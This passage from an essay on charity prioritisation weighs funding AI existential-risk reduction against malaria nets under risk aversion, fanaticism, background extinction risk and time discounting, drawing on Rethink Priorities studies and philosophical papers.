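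That change can reverse the result. Suppose there is a 3% chance that everyone dies. A donor applying the squaring rule to the whole world starts with the worst outcome, in which nobody survives, and adds the improvement from survival multiplied by the square of its probability. The world is then worth 0.97² × 8.2 billion lives. Averting one microdoom raises 0.97 to 0.970001, which adds about 15,900 lives. Saving 8,200 people from malaria adds about 7,700, because they benefit only if the world survives. AI work, which the same rule had made almost worthless, is now about twice as good as malaria programmes.

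Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that being risk-averse about one's own difference can conflict with benevolence. Suppose 100 people will live if a coin lands heads and die if it lands tails. A donor can reverse this, so that they live on tails and die on heads, and also save one other person whichever way the coin lands. This improves the prospects from an even chance of 0 or 100 survivors to an even chance of 1 or 101. But compared with doing nothing, acting means 99 fewer survivors on heads and 101 more on tails. Under the squaring rule, acting scores −49, so the donor should not act. *Better difference-making views* suggests ways to avoid such results, such as comparing the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and the best with the best. In this example, acting then saves one more life in each comparison.

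If every donor is cautious, their combined result can also be worse. For example, 1,000 donors might each face the opening choice, with its 2% chance of saving 1,000 people. If they all squared probabilities, they would save 10,000 people in total. If they all gambled, and the outcomes were independent, they would save 20,000 on average and have about a 99% chance of saving more than 10,000.

This objection is weaker for extinction, because donors to AI safety are all trying to prevent the same event. If thousands of grants together cut the risk from 3% to 2%, there is still a 99% chance that they made no difference to whether humanity survived. An $8 course of malaria drugs in Chad also has only a small chance of preventing a death, about 1 in 380, but a million courses will almost certainly prevent thousands of deaths.

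### When the worst outcome is not extinction

Aversion to the worst outcomes favours preventing extinction only if extinction is the worst outcome. Pettigrew points out in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* that most work that raises the chance of a long happy future also raises the chance of a long miserable one.

Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +40. The squaring rule values survival at −100 + 0.7² × 200, or −2, which makes extinction slightly better. Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* reports that Lara Buchak, the philosopher who developed this kind of rule, also thinks moral choices call for a high degree of risk avoidance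 by default, especially when they mainly affect future people.

Many people will think a rule that recommends extinction must be wrong. But a donor who shares the worry behind it can try to make miserable futures less likely, without having to choose between survival and extinction. One way is to prevent a dictator from using AI to make a regime permanent.

### Rethink Priorities' 2023 studies

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) tests how much these attitudes change the ranking of causes. It compares malaria nets, a campaign for road safety laws in developing countries, campaigns for cage-free eggs, two projects for farmed shrimp, and projects to reduce existential risk. It divides the existential risk projects into cautious ones, which are more likely to have an effect and less likely to do harm, and risky ones, which have a larger expected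 benefit. It models each kind twice, with effects that last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

Besides expected value, the study uses three main kinds of rule:

- **Aversion to making no difference** gives extra weight to failure and harm, and counts existential risk work as a success only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.
- **Aversion to ambiguity** counts any cut in the probability of catastrophe as a benefit, but gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of that cut.
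- **Aversion to the worst outcomes** applies Buchak's rule to the state of the world.

The table shows results for moderate aversion to making no difference (the 5% threshold), the higher of two levels of aversion to ambiguity, and moderate aversion to the worst outcomes. Each point is a factor of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 spent, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

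| Project | Expected value | No difference | Ambiguity | Worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cautious existential risk work, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cautious existential risk work, longer effects | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky existential risk work, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Risky existential risk work, longer effects | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |

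Malaria nets rank last by expected value, but they rank above all the existential risk projects for a donor who is averse to making no difference. Even a donor with the milder 3% threshold would fund none of those existential risk projects. A second version of this rule, which gives more weight to larger harms, produced similar results.

Risk aversion also changes rankings within global health. The road safety campaign has about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same expected value as nets, but low to moderate aversion to making no difference cuts the campaign's value relative to nets by at least half.

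In a companion study, Rethink Priorities counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. It modelled 12 versions of a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. Two of them have nearly the same expected value, but one is much more likely to backfire. The table compares the approximate benefit per $1,000 of these two and of malaria nets, using the 3% threshold for aversion to making no difference.

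| Project | Expected value | No difference | Ambiguity | Worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Any effect has a 10% chance of being harmful | 190 | 2 | 130 | 25 |
| Any effect has a 45% chance of being harmful | 200 | −60 | 40 | 25 |

A donor who dislikes ambiguity can therefore still prefer existential risk work to malaria nets, and has good reason to choose projects that are unlikely to backfire. Donors should buy nets if they need their money to actually make a difference.

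Rethink Priorities says that aversion to the worst outcomes raises the value of existential risk work relative to other causes, but in its results that work's lead over malaria nets shrinks. In the second table, a tenfold lead nearly disappears. The studies rank eight possible worlds, in some of which hens and shrimp suffer immensely, so their results can differ from a simple model in which extinction is the only disaster.

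All these results depend on invented projects whose effects the researcher, Laura Duffy, chose by judgement. The companion study also makes two assumptions that favour existential risk work: that such work does more good than harm on average, and that a project that backfires raises the risk by less than a successful one lowers it.

### Rare outcomes that decide the average

Rethink Priorities built its first cross-cause model in 2023. The model drew 150,000 random combinations of inputs and calculated what a project would achieve in each, rather than multiplying best guesses. In most runs for existential risk work, the project had no benefit, because no catastrophe occurred or the project failed to stop one. In a few runs, the project saved humanity, which later settled the galaxy.

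Those rare cases contributed so much of the expected value that 150,000 samples were not enough to estimate it. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, about 86% of runs of that size will include no case in which it does. When the model allowed for a long future, the average swung between positive and negative from run to run, and stabilised only after billions of samples.

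The model's result depended most on how long humanity's successors survive and how fast they spread through space. Nobody has good evidence about either. The model also left out connections between inputs, which could matter as much. For example, if existential risk projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have expanded quickly, their expected value could be massively negative.

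Even for less speculative projects, unlikely combinations of extreme inputs accounted for much of the expected value. Rethink Priorities replaced this model in its 2026 work, and one of the new rules discounts the top 2.5% of outcomes. Rethink Priorities describes that threshold as a judgement call, and a different one would change the results.

### Fanaticism

A donor who follows expected value without any such limit can give up a sure benefit for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. *In defence of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, describes a donor who can spend $2,000 on malaria nets and save one life for certain. The donor could instead fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Expected value favours the research even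 if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and would still favour it if the nets saved a billion people.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite payoff so large that a gamble offering it at that probability is better than the sure benefit.

Some arguments for reducing existential risk come close to this. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) quotes Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Bostrom gives this estimate a 1% chance of being right and considers cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values that cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his figures give 10³⁰. Being wrong by a factor of ten billion doesn't change his conclusion, which shows how little the size of the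 risk reduction matters when the payoff is this large.

Wilkinson nevertheless thinks people should accept fanaticism, partly because intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

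His other arguments concern what follows from rejecting fanaticism. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more seems better again. Repeating this step often enough leads to a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Anyone who rejects that final gamble must either refuse one of the small reductions in probability, however large the reward, or deny that a series of improvements leaves things better overall.

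*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses the example of a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each later trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

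Each trade looked sensible, but together they were disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- A reckless theory gives up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory says that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

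A timid view can put an upper limit on the value of any outcome, so that extra lives add less and less as the total approaches the limit. But the value of saving people today may then depend on how many good lives there have already been. A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI work might therefore first have to study the population of ancient Egypt. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines arguments of this kind, and Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the argument about ancient Egypt against Russell's objections.

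Beckstead and Thomas argue that if donors are unsure which moral theory is right and average the theories by expected value, any confidence in a reckless theory makes the donors reckless too. A donor who divides money among worldviews by averaging their scores faces the same danger.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that decision theory is only a tool, and that people can set it aside without being irrational when huge values lead to bad results. This is a reasonable way to treat the devil's offers, but it gives donors no way to tell when the theory stops working. Donors to AI safety need to know whether they can still rely on it for their choice.

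### Whether AI safety is a long shot

Defenders of work on AI risk often reply that fanaticism is irrelevant because the danger is not tiny. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, which is higher than some risks people insure against, and some forecasters give much higher figures.

The reply is correct about the danger, but donors are paying to reduce it. In the earlier calculation, $1 billion lowered a 3% risk by about 0.01 percentage points, a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction. On the same assumptions, a $5,000 donation has a 1 in 2 billion chance. If the risk were 30% instead of 3%, those odds would improve only tenfold.

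Even so, a small donor does not need to be a fanatic. Under a rule that excluded every chance below one in a million, a $5,000 donation would not count but a $1 billion grant would, even though the grant could be made up of 200,000 such donations. It makes more sense to judge the combined effort. If the whole field cut a 3% extinction risk by a tenth, it would have about a 1 in 330 chance of preventing extinction. Governments and individuals routinely pay to reduce risks of that size.

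The payoff does not have to be astronomical either. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, spending the $1 billion on AI work would save about three times as many people in expectation as spending it on malaria programmes. Someone who accepts that gamble need not accept Wilkinson's positronium research. The charge of fanaticism is much more serious when AI work beats malaria nets only because the calculation includes 10²⁴ future people.

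### Why a dangerous world lowers the reward

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction can make preventing it less valuable, because people who survive one danger may soon die from another.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity would then survive for four more centuries on average. If someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and later risks stay the same, the average rises to 4.1 centuries. If the risk is 2% in every century, the average is 49 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises it to 49.1. The gain is a tenth of a century in both cases. Removing this century's risk would add just one century in either case.

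High risk weakens the argument even more if a project removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed share of the risk. Removing one point adds half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. Thorstad also considers a future in which each century is more valuable than the last. If value grows steadily, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century.

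This argument undermines claims that AI work is trillions of times as valuable as malaria nets, but AI work may still be more valuable. If the risk is 20% in every century, spending $1 billion to cut this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points adds an expected 0.0005 of a century. At 10 billion people a century, that is 5 million lives, compared with 250,000 from spending the same amount on malaria programmes. This twentyfold difference depends on counting future lives as much as present ones and on the guess that $1 billion would cut the risk by that much.

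Defenders of much larger figures can appeal to the "time of perils" theory, which holds that the risk will fall once humanity gets through the next century or two. Thorstad's results show that the figures depend heavily on the details of that theory. The table gives the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
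|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The value is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the world becomes extremely safe afterwards. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Humanity may become wiser or more united, but a world government would represent at most about 20 times as many people as today's largest countries, too small a change to cut the risk by a factor of thousands. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology drives most of the danger. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

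Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, which is a large omission for a comparison with AI work. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that advanced AI may be a danger people face only once, when it arrives, and that a benevolent AI system in permanent control could remove other threats. The reply suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though its author calls this a subjective judgement.

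Even a 5% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% a century would by itself make a cut in risk worth eight centuries, 80 times as much as the same cut in a world where the risk never falls. A donor only has to believe there is a reasonable chance that the world will become safe. But most of the benefit then comes from an optimistic scenario again. The scenario also carries a political danger, since an AI system with enough power to prevent every catastrophe could make a dictatorship permanent if the wrong people controlled it.

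### Discounting future lives

A donor can also give distant benefits less weight by applying a yearly discount rate. The table shows how many future lives then count as much as one life today.

| Yearly rate | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | 21,000 |
| 3% | 19 | 2.6 million | 6.9 trillion |

Discounting distant benefits by 1% a year shrinks them as much as assuming a 1% chance each year that they disappear. Either one therefore puts malaria nets ahead of AI work on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate.

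Some reasons for discounting future benefits are uncontroversial. A dollar will probably matter less to people who are richer, and a benefit planned for the year 3000 is worthless if nobody is alive to receive it. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the risk of extinction. That rate implies a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

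*Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that nobody knows the true extinction rate, and notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If annual extinction rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, almost entirely because the lower rate might be the true one. Uncertainty about the extinction rate therefore justifies a lower discount rate for the distant future than for the next century.

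Many philosophers reject discounting people merely because they will live later. A person's date of birth seems no more relevant to the importance of their suffering than their place of birth. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing one death today would be better than preventing 2 million deaths in 500 years, even if both results were certain. By the same reasoning, someone in 1526 could have valued one neighbour's life above the lives of 2 million people today.

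A donor may feel a stronger duty to people alive now, much as parents put their own children first. That is a reason to give present people some fixed extra weight, but it doesn't explain why someone born in 1,000 years should count for so much less than someone born in 500.

Discounting also does little to settle the comparison for benefits to people alive today. A rate of 1% a year reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe 20 years from now by only about 18%, which matters far less than the uncertainty about whether a grant would help prevent it.
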